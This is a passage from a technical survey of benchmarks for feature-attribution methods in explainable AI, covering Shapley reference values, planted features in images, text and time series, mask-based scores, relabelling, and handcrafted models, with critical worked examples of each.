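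The choice also determines whether a suite needs synthetic data. Only observational values require knowing the distribution of absent features given known ones. For interventional values, a builder can fill in absent features from the rows of a real table and calculate exact values relative to those rows. XAI-Bench implements both but uses observational Shapley values as its reference.

### How correlation affected the 2021 results

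XAI-Bench scores a method by the Pearson correlation between its attributions and the true Shapley values. Liu and colleagues reported these averages in 2021 for a multilayer perceptron trained on the nonlinear additive data with a feature correlation of 0.5:

| Method | Correlation with true Shapley values | Standard deviation over ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.012 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.023 |
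| LIME | 0.711 | 0.032 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.128 |
| Random control | 0.004 | 0.049 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.068 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.066 |

SHAPR estimates observational values, which are the reference here, from training rows that resemble the input. SHAP assumes that features are independent, so its estimates are closer to interventional values. Part of the gap between their scores therefore comes from the choice of reference, and SHAP would probably have scored better than SHAPR against an interventional one. The comparison is also unfair to L2X, a method based on mutual information, because its developers trained it on a million samples and Liu and colleagues could use only 1,000.

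Pearson correlation also misses some errors because it ignores the scale and overall level of the scores. In the two-feature example, the interventional answer (1, 0) has a correlation of 1 with the observational answer (0.75, 0.25), although both scores are off by 0.25. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) instead uses mean absolute error, which would be 0.25 here.

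Liu and colleagues then varied the correlation between features and measured faithfulness. Their version of this metric replaces one feature at a time with a value predicted from the other features, measures how much the output changes, and correlates those changes with the attribution scores. With linear data and independent features, most methods scored above 0.9. Faithfulness generally fell as the correlation between features rose, and LIME's fell by up to about 90% at a correlation of 0.99. MAPLE, which fits linear models to neighbourhoods of similar rows, stayed fairly stable on the nonlinear additive and piecewise constant data.

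Part of this decline probably comes from the metric. When five features all have correlations of 0.99 with one another, the standard deviation of any one of them given the other four is only 0.11, compared with 1 when they are independent. Replacing a feature then hardly changes the input, so a method's score depends on how well it ranks very small changes. A method that correctly reports how the model responds to larger changes can score badly. The model may also contribute to the decline, since training can divide the weights among nearly identical features in almost any way.

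Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) re-ran XAI-Bench with five methods and presented the results at the WorldS4 conference in July 2026. According to their abstract, MAPLE outperformed the Shapley-based methods when features were highly correlated, and correlation affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. They also report that performance fell as features were added, especially for LIME, and that a robust evaluation needs several random seeds. They give no scores in the abstract and do not name the metric behind the ranking. The metric matters because MAPLE did much worse than SHAP in the 2021 comparison with true Shapley values. The re-run supports the finding that correlation makes attribution harder, but it is weak evidence for choosing MAPLE.

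Gaussian data also favour methods that assume Gaussian data. Olsen and Christensen used eight features whose correlation falls with distance. At the highest setting, it is 0.9 between neighbouring features and about 0.48 between the first and last. Their labels combine cosines of single features with interactions between pairs. Methods that assume a Gaussian or near-Gaussian distribution estimated the Shapley values best at high correlation, but the same methods did notably worse on data from the Burr distribution. Builders who used only Gaussian features would have missed this, so a suite should include at least one other distribution.

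### The cost of exact answers

Each added feature doubles the number of subsets. Five features have 32 subsets, ten have 1,024 and twenty have 1,048,576. With 100 test rows and 1,000 random draws for each subset, five features require 3.2 million model outputs and twenty require about 105 billion. Alkhonini and Fkih found exact methods infeasible beyond ten features, while Sarpong and Commey's limit is 20. The practical limit depends mostly on how much computation each subset takes.

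The easiest remedy is to use few features, as XAI-Bench does with five and Olsen and Christensen do with eight. The attributions can then be calculated exactly, but the results are weak evidence of how well a method would work on business data with hundreds of columns.

Builders can also do the most computationally demanding step once and reuse the results. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes computing the average output for every subset of features, storing the results and loading them for each method under test. A suite that releases fixed models can include the stored results, so its users need almost no computation for this step. Users who train their own models have to repeat the calculation.

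Linear models reduce the computation further. A linear model's average output is its output at the average input, so with Gaussian features no random draws are necessary. Chen and colleagues also showed that the part of the calculation that doubles with each feature depends only on the covariances, so it only has to be run once for all rows. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (Aanes, 2025) fits a linear regression to a model's predictions for every subset of features and estimates all the regressions jointly, in one case more than two million within minutes. For a nonlinear model, though, a linear regression only approximates the average output, so the technique is better suited to producing attributions than to checking them.

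Another shortcut works for interventional values when the model is a known sum of single-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$. The value of feature $i$ is then $g_i(x_i)$ minus the average of $g_i$. For example, if a handcrafted model contains the term $x_3^2$, which averages 1, and the input has $x_3 = 2$, the third feature gets $4 - 1 = 3$. The shortcut works for any number of features, but it rules out interactions and usually trained models as well.

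Otherwise, builders can sample the orders in which features are added. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a network trained on many synthetic tables to predict Shapley values. The Shapley values used for training are exact for small tables and sampled for larger ones, and they come from several estimators and random seeds to limit the bias of any single one. Sampled values are reasonable in a benchmark too, provided the builders publish the sampling error and don't rank methods whose scores differ by less than that error.

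### Designs that avoid Shapley values

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that most earlier reference answers for tabular data either define importance for the whole data set or ignore the trained model. They instead place three features on a grid from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether $0.5\sin(\pi x_1/2) + 0.25\sin(\pi x_2/2) + 0.125\sin(\pi x_3/2)$ exceeds 0.6. To score a feature, they lower it by one step and record how far the trained model's output falls.

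This takes one extra model output per feature, requires no reference input and keeps every altered row on the grid unless the feature is already at 0. But such a small step measures a slope, so it has the same drawbacks as slopes do for measuring contribution. A classifier's output is also nearly flat far from its decision threshold, so many rows probably have reference scores close to zero for all three features.

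*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) introduced an attribution method together with three data generators that are a good example of current design. Each generator produces 5,000 rows with 20 features and three classes. It calculates a score for each class, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and assigns the row to the class with the highest score. Only the first five or six features, numbered from $x_0$, affect the label.

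| Generator | Scores for the three classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | Three weighted sums of $x_0$ to $x_4$, with weights between 0.5 and 2 in size and random signs |
| Sparse nonlinear | $\sin(x_0) + x_1^2$; $x_2x_3 + x_4$; $\cos(x_0 + x_1) + x_3^2$ |
| Interaction | $x_0x_1 + x_2$; $x_3x_4 + x_5$; $x_0x_3 + x_1x_4$ |

For the linear data, the reference answer is each weight times the feature's difference from its mean, with the sign dropped and the results rescaled to add up to 1. Apart from sign and scale, these are the interventional Shapley values of the class score. For the other two generators, Katakam estimates the slope of the true class score with respect to each feature by changing the feature by 0.0001 in each direction, then multiplies the slope by the feature's value. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of features, so 20 features are easy to handle.

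The reference answers for the nonlinear scores have the same weakness as Gradient × Input. For the first interaction score, $x_0x_1 + x_2$, the slopes at $x_0 = 2$, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$ are 1, 2 and 1. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5, although the score is 3. After rescaling, the reference answer is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), whereas Shapley values relative to zero would be 1 for each feature, or a third each after rescaling. In the sparse data, $\sin(x_0)$ reaches its maximum of 1 near $x_0 = 1.57$, where its slope is zero, so the reference attributes nothing to $x_0$ even though it adds 1 to the score. Gradient × Input would therefore get full marks on a network that had learned the scores perfectly, but SHAP would not.

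A network can also classify well without learning these scores. Adding the same quantity to all three of its class scores leaves its predictions unchanged, so two networks with identical predictions can have different correct attributions for the winning class, and the reference answer can match only one of them. Each class score in the sparse data depends on only two or three features, and the other 17 or 18 are tied with a reference score of zero, so a metric that compares the top five features has to fill the remaining places arbitrarily.

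Katakam scores the methods only on rows that the network classifies correctly, because a wrong prediction may rest on different features, but so can a correct one. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data, including any labels that the added noise changed, which it could hardly have done without memorising some of the noise. It may well have used some of the irrelevant features to do so, and an attribution method that correctly attributed predictions to them would lose points.

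## Planting known features in images, text and time series

Even a small greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels has 4,096 features, too many to calculate Shapley values by going through every subset. Builders of suites for images, text and time series usually accept a simpler reference answer. They insert a feature that determines the label, such as a shape, a word or a burst of oscillation, and record its location in a mask, which has a 1 for every pixel, word or time step in the planted feature and a 0 for all others.

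### Scoring an attribution against a mask

Suppose a time series has ten steps and the planted feature occupies steps 4, 5 and 6. Two methods return the scores below, and a flat map, which gives every step the same score, serves as a control.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** | **5** | **6** | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
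| Method B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two scores rank A and B in opposite orders. Relevance mass accuracy, the share of attribution inside the mask, is 9/16 = 0.56 for A and 8/10 = 0.80 for B. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the top k features that are inside the mask, where k is the number of features in the mask, here three. A's top three are all inside, so A scores 1.00. B's top three are steps 5, 7 and 8, and only one of them is inside, so B scores 0.33.

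| Score | Method A | Method B | Flat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution inside the mask | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Share of top three steps inside the mask | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.30 on average |
| Pointing game | hit | hit | hit 30% of the time |
| Earth mover's score | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The pointing game only checks whether the highest-scored feature is inside the mask. The earth mover's score measures how far, on average, one would have to move the attribution to match the mask. It divides that distance by the largest possible one (nine steps here) and subtracts the result from 1. The flat map gets 0.80 because no step is very far from the window, so a score of 0.85 would be only slightly better than that of a map with no information.

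A mask contains no information about sign, size or order within the region. Multiplying all of A's scores by ten changes nothing in the table. If A had returned 4, 3 and 2 inside the window instead of 3, 3 and 3, both shares would stay the same. Many suites also discard signs before scoring, so a method can get a perfect score even if its attributions for the planted feature are negative, meaning that the feature counted against the prediction. For the earlier model $4a + 2b + c$, a mask of its three features gives the coefficients and both lists of contributions a perfect share of 1, despite their different rankings.

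Some software also offers the mean absolute error between the attribution and the mask. A 1 in the mask means only "relevant", so this metric can penalize attributions of the right size. For example, a correct contribution of 3 would count as an error of 2.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim built BAM by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images of each pair. Every object appears in every scene, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. BAM's masks cover the pasted objects, but its reference answers are only relative. A network trained to classify objects was right on 91.1% of test images, 93.1% when grey pixels replaced the scene, and 9.7%, about chance, when the object was missing. A network trained to classify scenes was right on 94.0% with the objects present, 95.5% without them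 and 9.8% with the objects alone.

These differences support three scores:

- **Model contrast** is the average attribution inside the object's mask for the object network, minus the same average for the scene network. It should be large.
- **Input dependence** uses only the scene network. It is the share of images in which the object gets less attribution than the patch of scene it covers, and random masks give about 50%.
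- **Input independence** adds a dog that an optimiser has adjusted until it barely affects the network's output. The score is the share of images in which the attribution of that region changes by less than 10%.

In the 2019 results, Grad-CAM had the highest model contrast of the methods that score pixels. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best on input dependence. They also did well on input independence, while most other methods gave the irrelevant dog much more attribution in over 80% of images. Guided backpropagation outlined the dog even in networks that relied on it very little. Plain gradients had low model contrast despite doing well on the other two scores, so Yang and Kim advise choosing a method by the score that matters for the application.

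They also trained ten scene networks, adding a dog to every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The more classes share the dog, the less it reveals about the scene. Removing the dog from bamboo-forest images lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when one to six classes had dogs, and by at most 2 points when seven or more did. The ten networks therefore provide roughly two levels of importance. Grad-CAM's attributions closely followed the loss of accuracy, but this mostly shows that they differ between networks where the dog is useful and networks where it is not.

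### Tetrominoes on noise

In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues specified the important pixels using two tetrominoes (the four-block shapes from Tetris), a T and an L. In three of the four tasks, each image is a weighted sum of shape and background, $\alpha \times \text{shape} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{background}$, where $\alpha$ controls how visible the shape is.

| Task | What determines the class | Mask |
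|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right | Both positions |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, which scale the background instead of adding to it | Both positions |
| Translation and rotation | A T or an L anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90° | The shape in that image |
| XOR | Both shapes are present, with the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other | Both shapes |

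The first two masks include the position where there is no shape, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. In the XOR task, neither shape on its own is informative about the class, as with the two coin flips in the discussion of data ground truth. Clark and colleagues therefore also count a feature as important if the construction of the data links it to the label.

Each task comes with three backgrounds: white noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, so pixels just outside a shape become suppressor variables for the noise inside it. Clark and colleagues trained up to three kinds of model on each of the twelve data sets, adjusted $\alpha$ until average accuracy was above 80%, and scored only images the models classified correctly.

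They used the earth mover's score and both shares from the example above. They accept that a model might use only part of a shape, and that an attribution showing this would be equally correct. The share of attribution inside the mask allows for this, since a map that highlights a quarter of the shape and nothing else gets 1. But that map also gets 1 if the model uses the whole shape, so this score cannot detect omissions.

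None of the sixteen methods was best in every case. Smoothed backgrounds usually lowered the scores, and networks with similar accuracy could have very different attribution scores. PatternNet, designed partly to reject suppressors, did best on XOR but worse when the shapes moved. LIME often failed to produce sensible maps at this image size, though it did better on an 8 × 8 version. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter, one of the two edge-detection controls, outperformed nearly all the methods on the XOR and translation tasks.

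The drop on smoothed backgrounds is evidence of false positives only under a data ground truth, since the surrounding pixels were useful to the networks. The Laplace result is weaker evidence against the methods than it looks, because heavy smoothing removes nearly all sharp edges from the background and leaves little except the shape for an edge detector to find. Clark and colleagues suggest taking the translation results "with a pinch of salt", since the shapes had to be very visible for the models to learn the task.

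### Shapes on crowded backgrounds

For *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) built a dataset whose backgrounds carry no information about the class. They drew circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The six classes share the same pool of backgrounds, with different pictures for training and testing. Colour, size, rotation and position vary at random, and some shapes are very small, which makes the test harder for methods that produce coarse maps. They reasonably assume that their networks rely on the shapes, because the networks reached about 99% accuracy.

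The mask for a planted shape can be in the right place and still include or omit the wrong pixels. A network may recognise a triangle from its corners alone, so a mask of the whole triangle would include pixels the network doesn't use. A network may also need the pixels inside an empty circle to tell it from a filled one, and a mask that covers only the outline would leave those pixels out.

Scoring by cosine similarity makes this problem worse. The score is 1 when the map is proportional to the mask and falls when the map leaves out part of the mask. A map that gives equal scores to a quarter of the shape's pixels and zero to everything else gets only 0.5, even if the network uses exactly those pixels.

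Domeniconi and colleagues ran ten methods on four networks, mainly to find out which metrics that need no mask agree with cosine similarity. Their own metric, ARCC, agreed best, and the widely used Average Drop agreed least. Part of ARCC's agreement could arise because both it and cosine similarity give higher scores to maps that fill the whole shape. They repeated the test on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts, where ARCC and an existing metric, ROAD, performed about equally well.

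### Patterns hidden in time series

Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, released a Python package for a design that researchers had been rebuilding for each new study. Each series is the sum of a background and a feature,

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{n} + \mathbf{f},$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is zero outside a window, and the window is the mask. The background can be noise, a random walk, a trend or a seasonal pattern. In Baer's example, a series has 100 steps of noise, and a random window of 30 steps contains a single pulse in one class and an oscillation in the other. With several channels, each can have its own feature and its own window. The package calculates eight scores, including the two shares and the pointing game.

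The paper describes the software without comparing methods, but an earlier study used the same design to do so. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, gave both classes the same pattern and made it twice as strong or twice as long in one of them. The patterns were level shifts, pulses, sine waves and rising trends, in series of 150 steps. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which measures how well the method ranks steps inside the window above the rest, and rescaled it so that random scores get about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Here are two of their sixteen combinations of data and network:

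| Data, network and class | Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, ResNet: weaker class | 0.219 | 0.170 | 0.308 |
| Sine waves, ResNet: stronger class | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.681 |
| Level shifts, InceptionTime: shorter class | 0.033 | 0.147 | 0.025 |
| Level shifts, InceptionTime: longer class | −0.002 | −0.101 | −0.183 |

Occlusion replaces parts of the input and records how the output changes. For the longer level shifts, all three methods did no better than random, although the network classified every test series correctly. Baer and colleagues suggest that the methods highlight the points where the level changes rather than the whole window. A network could measure the length of a shift from its two ends, so highlighting only those points may well describe the model accurately. If a method highlights ten steps at the ends of a 60-step window and scores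 all other steps randomly, on average only 46% of its top 60 steps will be inside the window, compared with 40% for purely random scores.

Averaged over methods and networks, the stronger or longer class got higher scores in seven of the eight datasets. Baer and colleagues conclude that the methods work better for one class than the other, but the difference may arise because the mask suits one class better. A short oscillation differs from a long one in that it stops early, and the evidence for that lies just outside the window. Clark and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by masking both positions.

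Another possible leak comes from standardisation. Baer and colleagues rescaled the series to a common mean and variance before training, apparently one series at a time. Take the level shifts with heights of 1 and 2, which cover 40% of the series, and background noise with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the whole series is $\sqrt{1 + 0.24} = 1.11$ in the weaker class and $\sqrt{1 + 0.96} = 1.40$ in the stronger one. Dividing by these numbers reduces the noise to 0.90 in the weaker class and 0.71 in the stronger one, so a network can now learn a good deal about the class from the background alone. A method that correctly reports a network's use of the background will lose points. Baer warns that a generator can introduce such differences in signal statistics by accident. Builders can avoid this leak by scaling every series with the same constants, and can look for others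 by training a network on the background with the window cut out.

### Evidence marked by people

Text suites often use human-made masks. *ERASER* (2019) collects existing and extended text datasets for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or answering a question about a passage. Annotators marked the words or passages that support each answer. The benchmark scores how well a model's stated evidence agrees with the annotators', and it has separate scores for faithfulness.

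If an annotator marks three words and a method selects four, two of which match, precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3, and the F1 score, which combines them, is 0.57. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) provides this score and two similar ones in an evaluation toolkit for text classifiers.

These scores measure plausibility, meaning how well an attribution matches what people consider relevant. The annotators explained the correct answer without reference to the model under test. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes one of ERASER's datasets, which contains common-sense questions. Crowd workers highlighted the words in each question that justified the correct answer, but a model may reach the same answer from other words.

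Suppose a classifier has learned to call a review positive whenever it mentions Clint Eastwood. In the review "Eastwood directs a gripping thriller", an annotator marks "gripping" as the evidence that it is positive. When attribution methods are scored against that annotation, one that correctly reports the model's reliance on "Eastwood" gets 0, while one that wrongly reports "gripping" gets 1. A developer looking for shortcuts needs the opposite ranking.

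An accurate model must use the circles and triangles, because they are the only useful clue in their images, but a film review contains many clues, and a classifier can be accurate using ones that nobody marked. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, similarly distinguishes in its catalogue of evaluation methods between references that the data generator uniquely defines, which can test fidelity to the model, and human annotations, which test plausibility.

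The method that scores best on plausibility may not score best on faithfulness. Dhaini and colleagues compared eight methods using one language model and one dataset of film reviews. SHAP agreed best with the human marks, while DeepLIFT had the best overall faithfulness scores. With only one model and one dataset, these results don't establish a general ranking. Plausibility is still worth measuring when the aim is to help people, for example by highlighting passages for someone who labels documents, as long as nobody treats the score as evidence about the model.

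### Planted shortcut words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted words that the model had to use. They began with a real sentiment classifier on which attribution methods disagreed. One gradient method gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, Gradient × Input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. Human annotations could not show which method was right.

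They invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original data, such as "#0" and "#1", and used them in three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

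To make each example, they inserted the tokens at random positions in a real text and set the label according to the rule, regardless of the text's content. These examples enlarged each dataset by 20%. For the second and third kinds, they also put single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model could not treat the presence of one token as a signal.

They then tested whether the models had learned the rule. On new texts that all contained the shortcut, accuracy was at least 99.7% for BERT, a widely used language model, and 99.8% for an LSTM, an older type of network. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so no other words could explain the high accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

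The mask consists of the shortcut tokens. The first score is the share of top-ranked tokens inside it, using one token for the simplest rule and two for the others. The second, mean rank, is how far down the list one must go to find them all. If the two tokens are in first and seventh place, the scores are 0.5 and 7. The second score matters to a developer who will read only the top few words. (The printed formula for mean rank subtracts the two sets of tokens in the wrong order, so anyone implementing it should follow the verbal definition.)

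Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Choices such as the reference input, or whether the gradient is computed from the probability or the logit, could change a method's performance considerably. The results date from 2021 and may not carry over to current large language models.

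Their checks justify putting the shortcut tokens at the top of the ranking, but not giving every other word a score of zero. In a glowing review that the shortcut labels negative, the other words may still push the model a little towards "positive". Metrics based on the top of the ranking allow for this, but measuring the share of attribution inside the mask would penalise a method for showing it. The invented tokens are easier to learn than most real shortcuts, because they never appear with the wrong label by chance. Bastings and colleagues note that ordinary words would work too, provided the builder removes every counterexample. For "not" to signal a negative review, for instance, no positive review in the data may contain it.

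## Making sure the model uses the features it is supposed to use

A planted feature is the right reference answer only if the trained model relies on it. In the earlier example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model used $C$ and $D$ in place of $A$ and $B$, the features that determined the label. Suppose all four are Gaussian, the label is 1 when $A + B$ is above zero, and $C$ and $D$ are noisy copies of $A$ and $B$, each with a correlation of 0.99 to its original. A model that predicts 1 when $C + D$ is above zero gets over 95% of the labels right, but a correct attribution for it scores 0 against a mask of $A$ and $B$.

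Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer demonstrated this fault in graph neural networks in 2021. Agarwal and colleagues applied the argument to tabular suites, adding that the problem grows as the rule behind the labels becomes more complex. They also criticize XAI-Bench for this fault, which seems misplaced because its Shapley values describe the trained model. The criticism does apply to any suite that takes its correct answers from the data and doesn't control which features the model learns to use. Builders have tried to prevent the fault by controlling the data, the labels or the model's weights, and some avoid it by measuring what the trained model does.

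### Leaving the model no substitute

SynthGauss, the data generator in OpenXAI, removes the substitutes. With its default settings it works like this:

1. Place ten cluster centres in a space of 20 features, each 6 units from the origin along its own axis.
2. Scatter rows around each centre, with every feature varying independently and with a standard deviation of 1.
3. For each cluster, choose which features count. Each feature has a 25% chance, so on average five count. The resulting list of ones and zeros is the reference answer for every row in the cluster.
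4. Draw a weight between −1 and 1 for each feature, and calculate the label from the weighted sum of the features that count.

Within a cluster, no feature is correlated with any other, so nothing can play the part of $C$ or $D$.

To support this design, Agarwal and colleagues prove that if features are independent, clusters are well separated and each cluster has one correct answer, then the most accurate model will follow that answer. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model ranked the features in some cluster differently from the rule behind the labels, one could build a more accurate model with the right ranking.

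The paper's main text claims this for "any accurate model", but the theorem covers only the most accurate one. Lee and colleagues object that real training falls short of that accuracy, and OpenXAI's own models support their objection. On the synthetic data, the neural network reached a test accuracy of 90.32% and the logistic regression 81.76%. The logistic regression could not have followed the masks however well it was trained, because it has one set of coefficients for the whole table and the ten clusters have different masks.

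Even a very accurate model can get the order of feature importance wrong. Suppose only two features affect the answer, both centred on zero, with weights of 0.50 and 0.49. A model that swaps the weights gives a different answer for only about 0.6% of rows, and a small test set might contain none of those rows.

The masks also leave out information that the model needs. A model must identify a row's cluster before it can apply the right weights, and the third feature helps identify the cluster because it averages 6 in the third cluster and 0 in the others. Yet three times out of four the mask marks this feature as irrelevant. Its gradient could correctly be near zero, since small changes leave the row in the same cluster. SHAP replaces the value with ones from other clusters, so it could correctly give the feature a lot of credit and score lower as a result. The masks therefore suit methods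 that measure slopes, such as gradients.

Independence also removes the hardest cases, because correlated features cause the fault. SynthGauss lets users correlate the features, but the theorem then no longer applies.

### Making the planted feature necessary

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) start with natural data and destroy the information in its original features. They imagine X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre, which stamps the time in a corner of its images. A network trained to detect cancer might use the timestamp or the medical signs a doctor would use. Until someone finds out which the network uses, nobody can say whether an attribution should highlight the corner.

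The procedure first reassigns the labels. Each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one, so a model that uses only the original features has an expected accuracy of at most $p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, those features carry no information about the new label. The second step alters the images according to the new label, for example by adding a stamp to only the positive ones. A model whose accuracy is clearly above $p^*$ must then be using the stamp.

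A model could also beat the limit by luck. If the test set has $N$ images, the chance that a model limited to $p^*$ gets at least $k$ of them right is at most

$$\sum_{n=k}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

A model that answers each question correctly with probability $r$ has about a $10^{-44}$ chance of getting at least 190 out of 200 right if $r = 0.5$. The chance rises to 0.8% if $r = 0.9$, because the model would then get 180 right on average.

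As in XAI-TRIS, the reference region has to include every place where an alteration could have appeared, because a model can use the absence of an alteration as evidence. Zhou and colleagues also trained a model without relabelling, on a data set that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2020. In these images, the background perfectly predicts whether the animal is a dog or a bird. The model was highly accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both, so Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that a correct attribution should cover only the background does not follow.

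For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species, with $r = 0.5$. In each run they altered part of every positive image by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, adding noise or adding a watermark. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these they expected nearly all of the attribution to fall in the altered region. None of the five attribution methods they tested consistently placed it there. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of the attribution there, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Attribution to the region should also have risen with accuracy during training, but only SHAP on watermarks showed this clearly.

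These results are good evidence that the methods can miss an artefact, but the expected score of nearly 100% is too strict. A network with high accuracy must use the altered region, and it may also use other pixels. It may well compare a patch with the surrounding pixels to detect that the patch is unusually bright or blurred. Those pixels then act as suppressor variables, and a correct attribution would assign them some importance. Detecting a watermark requires less comparison, which may partly explain why SHAP did better on watermarks.

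Zhou and colleagues also varied $r$ from 0.5 to 1. They calculated Shapley values for two groups of pixels, those inside the altered region and those outside it, using the network's accuracy as the payoff. For a nearly perfect network, the altered region should get a share of at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% at $r = 0.8$. As $r$ rose, the share SHAP gave the region fell as expected for watermarks but not for the other alterations. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because the minimum share applies to accuracy over a whole data set, whereas SHAP's scores explain single outputs.

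The same procedure works on text. In 12,000 beer reviews with random labels, Zhou and colleagues changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. They then examined its attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the review. Some researchers treat these weights as attributions. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention on average over 11 training runs. In a harder version, only the articles in the first half of a review predicted the label. Those articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, but the standard deviation was 25.7 percentage points, so the same behaviour could be explained very differently from one training run to another.

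Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. These models nearly always found the articles in the simple version. In the harder version, they also selected articles unrelated to the label, which would mislead a reader about which words mattered.

Relabelling's main weakness is that it provides guarantees only for models trained on the altered data. A hospital cannot use it to find out whether its existing cancer model relies on timestamps. But the hospital can train a second model that must use timestamps and check whether its chosen attribution method highlights them. Zhou and colleagues recommend this "dry run" before analysing the real model.

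### Setting the weights by hand

We know how a handcrafted model uses its features because its behaviour is set by hand instead of learned from data. Each handcrafted model in XAI-Units isolates one kind of behaviour, like a unit test in software. Lee and colleagues also train an ordinary network on each data set for comparison.

Their test of conflicting features includes features that cancel the effect of others. For instance, a normal temperature might lower a patient's estimated risk of death, but means little if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. A minimal network with this behavior is $\max(0,\ 2x - 100c)$, where $c$ is 1 if the cancelling feature is present and 0 otherwise. With $x = 3$, the output is 6 without the cancelling feature and 0 with it.

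When both $x$ and $c$ are present, Lee and colleagues get the reference answer by starting from zeros and adding $x$ first, then $c$, which gives $x$ a score of 6 and $c$ a score of −6. Gradient methods return 0 for both, because the network's output is flat at zero there. Adding $c$ first and then $x$ also gives 0 and 0, so these scores are not necessarily an error. The Shapley values, which average the two orders, are 3 and −3. Each pair adds up to the output of 0. The reference answer of 6 and −6 is probably the most useful one for a doctor because it shows the conflict, but it is not the only correct answer, even though the network is known exactly.

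The Boolean OR test has ten features with values of 1 (true) or −1 (false). The output is 1 if any feature is true and −1 otherwise. The reference answer is the difference in output between the input and one in which every feature is false, which is 2, divided equally among the true features. If three are true, each gets ⅔ and the others get 0. These are also the Shapley values, because the true features are interchangeable.

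Lee and colleagues report the following mean squared errors, averaged over five trials:

| Method | Conflict, handcrafted | Conflict, trained | OR, handcrafted | OR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
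| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.180 |
| LIME, linear regression | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| LIME, Lasso | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.059 | 0.068 |

The table has no random control, but if each feature is true half the time, a method that returned zero for every feature would have an error of about 0.09 on the OR test. LIME does only slightly better, and KernelSHAP does much worse. Too few samples seems a likelier cause of KernelSHAP's poor results than the nonlinearity of the models, which is the explanation Lee and colleagues give. This is because KernelSHAP's regression recovers the exact Shapley values of any model if it covers every subset of features, and Shapley value sampling, which estimates the same values, did far better.

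In general, the methods did worse on trained networks than on handcrafted ones. Lee and colleagues expected this because a trained network may not match the reference answer. In the conflict test, however, the gradient methods did better on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the conflict over many neurons, so fewer gradients become zero. If so, part of the error on the handcrafted network comes from how they built it. The OR test also suggests this, since Gradient × Input's error was fifty times as large on the handcrafted network as on the trained one. Gradient methods are sensitive to differences in weights even when two networks compute the same function.

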